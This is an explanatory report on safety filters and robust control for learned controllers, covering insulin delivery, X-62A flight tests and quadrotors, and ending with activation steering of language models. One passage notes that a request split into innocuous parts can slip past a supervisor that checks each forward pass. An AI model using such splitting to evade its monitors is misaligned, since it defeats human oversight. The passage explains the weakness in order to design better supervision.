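Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted loss tends to select one whose loss the model underestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose 100 candidate plans all have a true loss of 10, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest predicted loss will be about 7.5 on average, which is 2.5 below the true loss. With 10,000 candidates the gap grows to about 3.9, so a more thorough search makes the prediction for the chosen plan worse. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would not reveal this bias.

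In a simulation by Schoellig and colleagues, a car has to reach a target across partly unmeasured terrain without exceeding a speed of 0.6. The planner models the terrain with a Gaussian process. Without a safety margin, it plans speeds up to the limit, and the car exceeds it. With a margin of two predicted standard deviations, the violations subside, but the cost that the planner minimizes is higher. Additional measurements in the unmeasured stretch then lower this cost at the same margin, without violations. The margin works here because the predicted standard deviation is realistic. With a badly chosen kernel, the planner would favor states where the model is wrong but its predicted standard deviation is small.

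### Rohrs's examples and the X-15

Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves, are much older than these learned models. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), researchers proved in the 1970s that adaptive controllers for linear plants with unknown parameters become optimal in the long run. The proofs assumed that the model had the right form. *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists work by Egardt (1979), Rohrs and colleagues (1981), and Ioannou and Kokotovic (1983) showing that omitted dynamics or particular disturbances can make such controllers unstable.

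In the best-known example, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein gave the controller a first-order model, $\dot{y} = -y + 2u$, but the plant also had a well-damped lag about 15 times faster than the modelled part. Most engineers would routinely leave out such a lag. The model is stable under any amount of negative feedback, but a feedback gain above 17 causes a growing oscillation in the plant.

The controller adapts two gains, one for the command and one for the measured output. If the command is constant, many pairs of gains produce the right steady output, so the data do not determine which pair is correct. The update rule changes the feedback gain in proportion to the product of tracking error and output. A small sinusoidal disturbance in the measurement appears in both, so their product is positive on average and the gain slowly rises. The output looks normal until the gain passes 17 and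 the controller fails. Rohrs and colleagues also found a much faster failure when the command oscillates at about 16 radians per second, a frequency at which the lag reverses the effect of the input.

One remedy is projection, which stops the adapted gains from leaving a preset range. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that projection keeps all signals bounded, for any command, in a class of plants that includes the one in this example. The engineer must know a suitable range beforehand, so this guarantee also depends on information that the controller did not learn.

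*Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the theory to nonlinear plants. It proves stability if the omitted dynamics are at most a small fraction $\delta$ of the size of recent outputs and inputs, plus a constant of the same size. When the model is a neural network, its approximation error counts towards $\delta$. A larger network may reduce this error, but it can also lower the largest $\delta$ for which the proof holds. It is still unknown how these two effects balance, so a model that fits better does not necessarily make the controller safer.

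On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The accident often serves as a warning about adaptive control. The plane's MH-96 autopilot raised its own gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it. Near the top of its climb, the aircraft turned sideways, then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the autopilot sustained a violent pitch oscillation. The control surfaces were already moving as fast as their actuators allowed, and the gain stayed too high until the airframe failed.

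The accident shows that an adaptation rule can fail when the actuators reach limits that the rule does not account for. It does not show that adaptation alone caused the loss, because an electrical disturbance had degraded the controls earlier in the flight and Adams had probably misread an instrument. The MH-96 had worked on more than 60 earlier flights, but it had no stability proof, so the accident is not evidence against later adaptive controllers that have one.

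### Conformal error bounds

Conformal prediction gives an error bound for any learned model, including a neural network, without assumptions about how the errors are distributed. The engineer sets aside data that the training did not use and measures the model's errors on them. With $n$ such errors and a tolerated failure rate $\alpha$, the bound is the error at rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

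when they are sorted from smallest to largest. For 99 errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th. The next error stays below the bound with probability at least 95%, provided that it is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally likely. To cover whole runs of the plant, the engineer can take the largest error of each run as one data point. A 99% guarantee then takes at least 99 runs.

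As with chance constraints, this probability is an average, and the bound may fail every time in one rare and dangerous state. Feedback adds another problem, because using the bound changes the controller's behaviour and therefore the data to which the bound applies. Suppose the true growth factor of the one-number plant is 1.3, the model uses 1.2, and the calibration data come from a cautious controller that kept the state within 0.5. The errors are then at most 0.05. A controller that uses this bound has a narrow tube and will plan close to the limit of 2, where the error is 0.2. New calibration runs would give a wider bound and a more cautious controller, whose behaviour would again differ from that in the calibration data. The engineer can instead fix the controller completely and then calibrate on its runs, but the result holds only for that controller under those conditions.

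Another approach is to correct the margin while the plant runs. Li (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification*, uses a Gaussian process to learn an error set and adds a margin that the controller adjusts according to how often it has violated its limits. Li reports that in simulations of a voltage converter, this met the intended violation rate at a lower cost than other robust and stochastic controllers. The theory is less convincing. To keep the planning problem solvable, Li adds a slack variable that should loosen the limits when no plan fits. In the constraint as written, it tightens them, so the argument for recursive feasibility fails unless this is a sign error. The method also controls only the long-run violation rate, and the controller has to violate its limits some of the time to detect that its margin is too small.

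## How can a model-based filter keep a learned controller within limits?

Aswani and colleagues protected the plant from a bad learned model by checking every plan against a fixed model. A safety filter protects the plant from a bad learned controller as a whole. At each step the controller proposes an input, and the filter applies it if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. Because the filter does not model the controller, an engineer can retrain the controller, or put a human operator in its place, without redesigning the filter.

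A filter needs a monitor that uses a model of the plant to predict whether the learned controller's proposed input is safe, a fallback policy, and a rule for what to apply when the monitor rejects an input. A switching rule applies the fallback policy's input, while a correction rule applies the safe input closest to the proposed one.

### The Simplex architecture

In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) trace this separation of safety from performance to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues described in 1998 as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. In Simplex, a complex controller normally operates the plant, and a simple controller takes over when the plant is about to leave the region in which engineers have verified the simple controller.

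In the one-number plant, $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2x + u$ with $|u| \le 1$, suppose engineers have verified the rule $u = -0.7x$ for deviations up to 1.4, where its input stays below the cap. At $x = 1$ the complex controller proposes 0.5, which would take the state to 1.7. The monitor rejects that input, and the simple controller applies −0.7, which brings the state to 0.5. A correction rule would have applied 0.2, the largest input that keeps the state within 1.4. If the model's prediction may be off by up to 0.2, the largest safe input at $x = 1$ drops to zero.

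The complex controller can therefore work only where engineers have verified the simple one. The plant can recover from any deviation below 5, but this filter keeps the deviation within 1.4. Wabersich and Zeilinger note that larger safe regions are generally very difficult to compute.

### The predictive safety filter, step by step

A predictive safety filter enlarges the region by planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, developed it for linear plants, and *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) extends it to nonlinear ones. If the model is exact, the filter solves

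$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\|$$

subject to the model, the limits at every planned step, and the requirement that the path end in a terminal set $S_f$. Here $u_L$ is the learned controller's proposal. The constraints are those of receding-horizon control, but the cost concerns only the first input. The filter works as follows:

1. It measures the state and receives the proposal $u_L$.
2. It looks for a backup path of $N$ steps that respects the limits, ends in the terminal set, and starts with an input as close to $u_L$ as possible.
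3. It applies the first input of that path. If $u_L$ itself starts a valid path, it reaches the plant unchanged.
4. It keeps the rest of the path. If it finds no new $N$-step path at the next step, it plans with $N-1$ steps, which must succeed because the old path is still available. It continues to shorten the plan in this way until it finds a full-length path again or the plant reaches the terminal set, where a known controller takes over.

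Suppose the one-number plant must stay within $|x| \le 6$, the terminal set extends to 1.4, and the filter plans five steps. At $x = 3$ the learned controller proposes 0.5, which would take the state to 4.1. The four steps left in the plan could reach the terminal set only from deviations up to 3.26, so the filter instead applies −0.34, which takes the state to 3.26. If the learned controller keeps proposing inputs that would move the state outwards, the filter holds the plant at 3.26 indefinitely. This is safe, but the plant never approaches its target, because the filter's objective doesn't reward convergence.

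In ordinary receding-horizon control, the terminal set has to be invariant so that the controller can always extend the old plan by one step. With step 4, it is enough that a known controller keeps the plant within its limits forever from every state in the terminal set, even if the state later leaves the set. In step 4, the linear version follows the stored path, with a feedback correction for deviations, instead of planning again with a shorter horizon. If the terminal set is invariant, the linear filter always finds a new full-length path and doesn't need the stored one.

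### What the filter's theorem requires

A filter with a wrong model can push the plant out of the recoverable region. If the true growth factor is 1.3, the filter's input of −0.34 at $x = 3$ takes the state to 3.56, beyond that region's limit of 3.33. From there, the filter finds neither a five-step path nor the four-step path that step 4 relies on.

The linear filter uses a tube to prevent this. The earlier tube design has a limit of $|x| \le 2$, growth factors from 1.1 to 1.3, and a tube of half-width 0.4. If the controller proposes an input of 0.3 at $x = 1.5$, the largest input that a three-step filter allows is zero. With zero input, the plant moves to between 1.65 and 1.95, depending on the true growth factor.

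The nonlinear filter tightens its limits along the path, as Köhler and colleagues do. It also keeps the path where the model is reliable enough. A confidence map gives a set $\mathcal{E}(x,u)$ that contains the prediction error at each state and input, and the filter rejects any path on which this set exceeds a permitted size. New data shrink these sets, so the filter can allow paths through more of the state space. By the main theorem, for every choice of tightening there is a permitted error size $\hat e > 0$ for which the filter keeps the plant within all its limits at all times with at least the chosen probability. This guarantee is stronger than the chance constraints discussed earlier, which hold with a given probability at each step separately.

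The theorem shares three assumptions with robust receding-horizon control: a first backup path exists, the engineer knows a terminal set with a safe controller, and some feedback can pull nearby trajectories of the model together. It also requires that the confidence map contain the true error at all steps simultaneously with the chosen probability, and that the map change gradually with the state and input.

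The theorem gives no threshold for how small $\hat e$ must be. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest reducing it until every run in a sufficiently large set of simulations stays within the tightened limits, so in practice its value may be based on sampling.

The test of the nonlinear filter used a simulated pendulum that a learned policy had to swing from hanging to upright. The angle had to stay between −60 and 185 degrees, with upright at 180, and the initial data covered only positions near the bottom. The terminal set contained angles within 30 degrees of the bottom at speeds up to 30 degrees per second, and the input there was zero. A pendulum moving outwards at the 30-degree edge would briefly leave this set, but gravity would turn it back before it reached a limit.

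After eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of operation, the pendulum stood upright and had not violated a limit. Without the filter, the same learning policy violated the limits. The filter also intervened less often as the model improved. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger chose the tightening by simulation, and their confidence sets are one predicted standard deviation wide, which covers only 68% of cases if the error is normally distributed. The successful run therefore does not show that the filter guarantees safety with high probability. The tightening is also severe, reducing every limit by 2% at the first planned step and by 38% at the twentieth, and a plan of 58 steps would have no room left.

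All of this assumes that the filter measures the full state. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, warn that a filter that ignores estimation errors cannot in general guarantee safety. They add an observer with a bound on its error and use that bound to tighten the limits further. In the one-number plant with the limit of 2, the predicted next state must stay within 1.8. If the estimate of the current state may be off by 0.1, the growth factor increases this error to 0.12 in the next state, so the prediction must stay within 1.68.

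### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe set with a formula. The engineer looks for a function $b$ that is non-negative exactly on the safe set, and the filter applies the input closest to the proposal that satisfies

$$b(f(x_k,u_k)) - b(x_k) \ge -\alpha(b(x_k)).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero, increasing, and never greater than its argument. Since $b$ can fall by at most $\alpha(b) \le b$ in one step, it never becomes negative, so the safe set is invariant. The filter predicts only one step ahead and doesn't need a backup path.

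For the one-number plant, $b(x) = 5 - |x|$ with $\alpha(b) = 0.2b$ works. At $x = 3$, $b$ is 2 and may fall no lower than 1.6, so the next state may be at most 3.4. The filter therefore replaces a proposal of 0.5 with −0.2. If the learned controller keeps pushing outwards, the state approaches 5, but the remaining distance shrinks by at most a fifth per step.

The difficulty is finding $b$. If the limit is 6, the obvious candidate, $6 - |x|$, fails because at $x = 5.9$ even the strongest opposing input takes $x$ to 6.08, so no input satisfies the condition. According to Schoellig and colleagues, barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear plants, and the safe set such a function describes is usually smaller than the largest possible one.

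### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set by working backwards from the states that violate the limits. In the one-number plant, these are the states above 6 in magnitude. Even the strongest input cannot keep the plant within 6 if it starts above 5.83, so the calculation removes those states too. It then removes the states above 5.69, from which the plant cannot stay within 5.83, then those above 5.58, and so on. The cutoff approaches 5, which leaves the interval from −5 to 5 as the largest safe set.

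In continuous time, the same calculation involves solving a differential equation for a value function that separates safe from unsafe states. It accounts for model error by assuming the worst disturbance at every moment. If the growth factor could be as high as 1.3, the safe set shrinks to deviations of at most 3.33.

Solving for the value function usually requires a grid over the whole state space. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit of this approach at three or four state variables. Researchers have developed approximate and learning-based versions to handle more.

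### Where each method does its work

| Method | Safe set | Work before operation | Work at each step | One-number plant, limit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Explicit, close to the largest possible | Value function on a grid, exponential in the number of state variables | Evaluation of the stored function | Deviations up to 5 |
| Control barrier function | All states with $b(x) \ge 0$ | Search for a valid $b$ | Small problem with one safety condition | Up to 5 with the best $b$, less with others |
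| Predictive safety filter | Implicit: all states with a backup path | Small terminal set with a known controller | Planning problem over $N$ steps | Up to 3.55 with five steps, 4.42 with ten |

The predictive filter suits plants with many state variables because the terminal set can be small and simple, but it must solve a planning problem at every step. For nonlinear plants, this problem is usually nonconvex, so the optimiser may fail to find a path even when one exists. If the model is linear and the limits are linear inequalities, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably.

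Model predictive shielding, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as closely related, avoids the optimisation by simulating a fixed backup policy from the state that the proposal would produce. In the one-number plant, the proposal of 0.5 at $x = 3$ leads to 4.1, and the clipped rule $u = -0.7x$ brings the state back within 1.4 in eight steps. A shield that simulates at least eight steps therefore accepts this proposal, which the five-step filter rejected. With a poor backup policy, the shield would reject some proposals that a better policy could recover from.

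### Recovery after the state has left the safe set

A large enough disturbance or model error can push the plant to a state from which the filter finds no path and so has no input to apply. Soft state limits would give an input in every state, but Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that they do not guarantee that the plant will return to within the limits. A violation planned for three steps ahead can become an equally large one planned for two steps ahead, so the total violation may not fall.

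Their predictive control barrier function measures how far the plant is from having a safe path:

$$h_{PB}(x) = \min_{u,\xi}\; \alpha_f\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\xi_i\|.$$

Each $\xi_i \ge 0$ is the violation at planned step $i$, and $\xi_N$ measures how far the path ends from the terminal set. If the weight $\alpha_f$ is large enough, two additions make $h_{PB}$ decrease at every step until it reaches zero, where a path without violations exists. First, the limits become slightly tighter with each planned step, so a planned violation shrinks when it is one step closer. Second, a barrier function describes the terminal set, and outside the set some input must be able to lower the function's value. The filter first computes the smallest violations and then applies the input closest to the proposal that keeps the planned violations no larger than these.

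Suppose a push takes the one-number plant to 2.5, although its limit is 2. The filter plans two steps, tightens the limit by 0.05 per planned step, and has a terminal set that extends up to 1.4. Applying the strongest input, −1, at both steps gives the path 2.5, 2.0, 1.4. The first state exceeds its limit by 0.5 and the second exceeds the tightened limit of 1.95 by 0.05, so the violations add up to an $h_{PB}$ of 0.55. The filter therefore applies −1 whatever the learned controller proposes. Once the state reaches 2.0, a path without violations exists again, so $h_{PB}$ is zero and the filter accepts any proposed input from −1 to −0.45.

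Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a car that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line, with plans covering 2.5 seconds. They started it at the extreme points of the region from which their theorem guarantees recovery, and it returned to the safe set each time.

The theorem covers recovery from a single push, assuming that the model is exact and no further disturbance occurs. A permanently wrong growth factor violates the first assumption and can make the plant diverge even under full input, as happened earlier from $x = 4$. Convergence is also only asymptotic, with no general bound on how long the violation lasts, so the method is unsuitable where even a brief violation causes irreversible harm.

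### Certifying the network instead

A filter that plans has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, however fast the network is. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, avoid this computation by proving in advance that the network itself is safe. They train the network to imitate a robust receding-horizon controller $\kappa$ and treat the difference between the two as a disturbance on the input. If the difference never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the designer has made $\kappa$ robust to input errors of that size, the guarantees of $\kappa$ also hold for the network.

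The proof has to bound the difference between training points as well as at them. Let $L_{MPC}$ and $L_{NN}$ be the largest rates at which the outputs of the controller and the network change with the state, and let $\varepsilon_D$ bound the network's error on the training data. At a state $x$ near a training point $x^*$,

$$\|\kappa(x) - \kappa_{NN}(x)\| \le (L_{MPC} + L_{NN})\,\|x - x^*\| + \varepsilon_D.$$

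The error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ if some training point lies within

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{MPC} + L_{NN}}.$$

The training point must also lie in the same region of smooth behaviour as $x$, because the receding-horizon controller's output can change abruptly where different limits become active.

Alsmeier and colleagues applied this to a simulated chemical reactor with four concentrations as its state and a feed concentration between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre as its input. They allowed an error of up to 0.05 overall, a tenth of the input range, and up to 0.01 on the training data. With $L_{MPC} = 3.15$ and $L_{NN} = 3.5$, every state had to lie within 0.006 of a training point, which required 6,417,883 points. The network is small, with three hidden layers of 32 units each.

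Neither the network nor the original controller violated a limit from 100 new starting states and over 16,000 steps. The network's largest error was 0.00086, about 58 times smaller than the permitted 0.05. It took 0.59 milliseconds per step on average, about 35 times faster than the original controller's 20.73.

This certificate depends on two unproven conditions. First, the estimate of $L_{MPC}$ must not be too low. Training enforces the bound on $L_{NN}$, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated $L_{MPC}$ from finite differences at 10,000 states, which may miss the steepest place. Second, the nearest training point must lie in the right region, and they acknowledge that covering the state space densely does not ensure this. The 16,000 steps without a violation are consistent with both conditions but cannot establish them for every state.

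If it were sampled as densely as the reactor, at about 50 points per variable, a plant with eight state variables would need about 40 trillion training points. Evaluation time depends only on the network's size, so all the work these points require is done before operation, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

The certificate also applies only to one fixed network that imitates a controller with known guarantees. After retraining, an engineer has to check the error and $L_{NN}$ again. A network trained by reinforcement learning has no such controller to imitate, so the error condition does not apply, but a safety filter can still supervise the network.

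## What results has this kind of control had in practice?

Engineers have tried these methods on patients, a fighter jet and small drones. The evidence is strongest for automated insulin delivery, because physicians have compared it with ordinary treatment in randomised trials.

### Automated insulin delivery

People who take insulin try to keep their glucose between about 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages organs over years, while too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and an algorithm sets the dose that an insulin pump delivers. In control terms, the patient is the plant and the dose is the input. Each dose keeps working for several hours and the pump cannot remove it, so after an excessive dose the controller can only stop the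 pump and wait, or warn the patient to eat.

The model of the patient is incomplete in several ways. Meals are disturbances that the patient may misjudge or not announce. Insulin sensitivity is a parameter that differs between patients and changes with exercise and illness. The insulin still active in the body is a state that the glucose sensor doesn't measure. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also includes sensor and pump errors among these uncertainties.

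Zhang and colleagues use a transformer as the predictive model, and a planner searches for doses that also work when the predictions are perturbed. A separate safety layer then moves any dose outside programmed bounds to the nearest permitted value. The layer enforces these bounds whatever the network predicts, but it limits only the dose. A permitted dose can still be too large for someone who has just exercised, and several permitted doses in a row can add up to too much. Zhang and colleagues tested their controller on virtual patients, and they warn that good average results can hide low glucose in the most vulnerable patients.

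The review *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a randomised trial by a group at Cambridge. Their app, CamAPS HX, uses receding-horizon control and does not require patients to announce meals. The 26 participants, all on dialysis, spent 20 days with the app and 20 days on conventional insulin therapy, in random order. Their glucose was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the app and 37.7% without it. The difference of 15.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.2) amounts to about 3.6 hours a day. They spent 0.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the app and 0.2% without it, or about 1.5 and 3 minutes a day.

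Even with the app, glucose was above the target range's upper limit of 180 mg/dL about 47% of the time, so the range was far from a hard constraint. We would expect this from a controller that prioritizes avoiding low glucose, which is immediately dangerous.

The trial also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The app delivered an ultra-rapid insulin, and the participants couldn't see their sensor readings during conventional therapy. Both may have contributed to the difference.

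Control-IQ, a commercial system that also adjusts insulin using a glucose forecast, has been tested in more trials. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* summarises one by Wadwa and colleagues, in which 68 children under six used Control-IQ for 13 weeks while 34 had standard care with a glucose sensor. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ and from 54.9% to 55.9% with standard care. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials and finds a similar gain of 11.75 percentage points, but no significant change in low glucose during the day. For type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pools ten trials of closed-loop systems with 786 adults and finds a gain of 22 percentage points.

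Patients can benefit from feedback control that doesn't use a receding-horizon plan. The MiniMed 670G and 770G pumps use a form of PID control. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a trial comparing these pumps with injections. Among participants whose long-term glucose was already fairly good, those with the pumps spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than those on injections, or over an hour less per day. The trials enrolled different patients, so we cannot use them to rank the algorithms.

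Most of these trials are too small to measure how often severe lows occur, meaning lows in which the patient needs someone else's help. In the MiniMed trial, severe lows occurred 1.82 times per 100 patient-years with automated delivery, or about once in 55 patient-years. The app periods of the Cambridge trial add up to only 1.4 patient-years. One severe low occurred during those periods, while the algorithm was not running.

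### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight controllers on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16. Agents trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, in a programme run by the military research agency DARPA. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when an agent flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

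Developers trained the agents in simulation, so any difference between the simulator and the aircraft was a source of error. Shield AI, one of the developers, acknowledges in *Autonomy for the World* that the two did not match exactly. On early flights, the agent closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. The pilots suggested limiting the closing speed according to distance, and the engineers built that rule into the training.

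The supervisor was a system of "safety trips" that the aircraft had carried since the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, it monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot on board. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) notes that experiments are also confined to a smaller range of flight conditions than an F-16 can handle. As in the Simplex architecture, the supervisor does not need a model of the learned controller. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this system lets engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours.

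Nobody flew the agents without these safeguards, so there are no flights to compare against. Most of the public information comes from official statements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. This does not show how often the automatic trips activated or what happened on the other flights. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports DARPA's claim, made in a video, that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Officials declined to give the agents' win-loss record. The Test Pilot School's commandant said there was still no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

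The published results of the later flights are also incomplete. In autumn 2025, at least five agents flew about six flights in which they had to evade simulated missiles. Aerospace America reports that the crew took over once an agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded safety parameters, but not how often each happened. On one flight, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, instead of banking left and pulling back, and the crew felt themselves float out of their seats.

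In April 2026, agents used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. This count measures how well the agents did their task, not how often a supervisor had to intervene. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the school also tested rules for keeping agents within operator-set limits that month, but gives no measurements.

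Detailed measurements are available for another set of X-62A flights, in which a filter supervised a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. Their model treats the aircraft as a point mass, ignores wind, and assumes that the aircraft follows commands with a simple lag. The fallback policy is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and calculates the smallest margin $h$ to any limit along the way. It then blends the two commands,

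$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,h)},$$

where $\beta$ sets how close to a limit the filter begins to take over. Far from the limits the pilot's command passes almost unchanged, and at $h = 0$ only the fallback remains.

The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the aircraft stayed between the limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and in other tests it stayed out of a forbidden area. Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, although the aircraft's acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The filter capped the commanded acceleration exactly at the limit, and they attribute the overshoot to actuators whose response is more complicated than the lag in the model. The aircraft also oscillated mildly while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control shifted back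 and forth between the pilot and the fallback.

These flights did not use a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies a related filter to a neural network controller, but only in simulation, using a model identified from X-62A flight data.

### Safety filters on quadrotors

*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) applies a predictive safety filter to a real quadrotor. The filter corrects the roll and pitch angles that a learned controller outputs. It runs 25 times per second and plans ten steps, or 0.4 seconds, ahead. The largest model error was much higher on the real quadrotor than in simulation, which probably made the filter more conservative.

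In the main comparison, controllers that trained with the filter and related changes violated their constraints during training less than a seventeenth as often as one conventionally trained baseline, and a fifth as often as another, more cautious one. These figures do not measure how many violations the filter prevents in flight. Some violations were still possible during training because it used softened limits and added noise. In flight, these controllers also performed the task better, and the relative gain was larger than in simulation. A likely reason is that a cautious filter changes the plant's behaviour considerably, and a controller that trained without it has never experienced those changes.

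Other flight tests use control barrier functions, which check a safety condition at each step instead of planning a path. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a quadrotor received a constant command to fly forward at 1 metre per second through a hallway full of obstacles. A safety filter based on the barrier function intervened in many short periods, steering the craft around some obstacles and over another, and finally made it hover at a dead end. All the original constraints held, although the barrier function, which should never be negative, fell slightly below zero. The experimenters expected this because of modelling errors and changing observations.

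*FastBridge* (2026) reports four flights without a collision, with a smallest clearance of 0.167 metres. The filter's optimisation problem was feasible at 4,091 of 4,092 steps, and seven steps overran their time limit. If the flights were independent, four successes would rule out only collision rates above about 53% per flight, at 95% confidence. The thousands of steps do not tighten this bound, because steps within a flight are not independent trials.

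*LBA-CBF* (2026) directly compared a fixed-model safety filter with an adaptive one on a small quadrotor carrying a swinging payload past an obstacle. The fixed-model filter, which was not designed for these conditions, violated its safety constraint. The adaptive filter kept the quadrotor safe, and the experimenters then cut the rope in flight to test it against another abrupt change. The adaptive filter compares recent measurements with the predictions for 250,000 candidate disturbance forces. In these flights it used only the best-fitting candidate, so the test supports fast adaptation but not a guarantee of safety against every force that fits the data.

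Wrong measurements can also make a filter fail. In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), experimenters falsified a quadrotor's position readings by replacing them with a constant or rescaling them. An ordinary filter then let the quadrotor enter the forbidden region. A filter designed for such attacks used a second, independent set of sensors to bring it back to safety.

### What made these plants suitable

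In all three applications, a few measurements were enough for control. The insulin controller receives one glucose value at a time. The filter on the X-62A uses eight state variables and controls two inputs. Cameras around the laboratory measure the position of some of the quadrotors. Some important quantities, such as the insulin still active in the body, are not measured, but their effects show up in repeated measurements, often early enough for the controller to correct for them.

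The limits were also easy to state. Minimum altitude, maximum acceleration, minimum distance to a wall and minimum glucose level are all limits on quantities that instruments can measure. People had agreed on these limits before the controller ran, and an observer could check afterwards whether they had held. It is much harder to say in advance which insulin dose is too large, because that depends on the patient and what they have recently eaten.

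The fallbacks differed in quality. The X-62A's safety trips had been in use for decades, and engineers had tuned the level turn in simulations and with pilots. A quadrotor in still air can usually hover. Stopping an insulin pump is safe only for a limited time, because glucose eventually rises, and it has no effect on insulin already in the body. When the algorithm is off, the patient or a carer has to take over.

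A fallback also needs time to work. Bill Gray, the test school's chief pilot, told The Air Current that after a safety trip, things seem to keep getting worse at first, then slowly improve. The trip therefore has to occur while the aircraft still has enough room to recover.

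## How is a language model treated as a plant, and how well can it be steered?

An insulin controller takes a step whenever its sensor reports a new glucose value. With a language model, a supervisor can treat each layer, each token or each turn of conversation as a step. This choice determines what the state is and what the supervisor can change.

### Layers, tokens and turns

| Clock | State | Input | Disturbance |
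|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Activation at the final token | Vector added to the activation | Errors of the simplified layer model |
| Token | Text so far | Change to the next token's probabilities, or to the strength of steering | Random choice of the token |
| Conversational turn | Conversation so far, plus what the user knows and wants | Added instruction, or a withheld or rewritten reply | The user's next message |

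On the layer clock, each step is one layer, and a run is one forward pass, which computes a single token. A run has a few dozen steps, which all differ because each layer has its own weights. Attention also brings in activations from earlier tokens, but these stay fixed during the pass. On the token clock, each step is a whole forward pass, and a run has no fixed length. On the turn clock, each step is one turn of the conversation. Part of the state is in the user's head, where the supervisor cannot measure it, and the user may write the next message specifically to defeat the supervisor.

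A supervisor that succeeds on a fast clock can still fail on a slower one. For example, if a user asks for a dangerous procedure in ten innocuous parts, a supervisor that checks each forward pass separately may not detect the danger. Most of the methods below still use the layer clock, where the supervisor has the exact equations. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, earlier control-theoretic work mostly focused on tokens.

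### Moving an activation into a safe region

LiSeCo, short for linear semantic control, is one of the simplest controllers on the layer clock. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso describe it in *Linearly controlled language generation with performative guarantees* (2025). Before operation, the engineer collects activations from texts with and without an unwanted trait. At each layer, the engineer fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activation's entries that is high when the trait is present. The safe region contains all activations whose reading is at most some limit $c$. While the model runs, the controller takes the reading $\hat\xi = w^\top z + b$. If the reading is above $c$, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings the activation into the region:

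$$u = \frac{c - \hat\xi}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Suppose an activation has only two entries, (3, 1), with $w = (1, 2)$, $b = 0$ and a limit of 3. The reading is 5, so the controller adds (−0.4, −0.8). The new activation, (2.6, 0.2), has a reading of 3.

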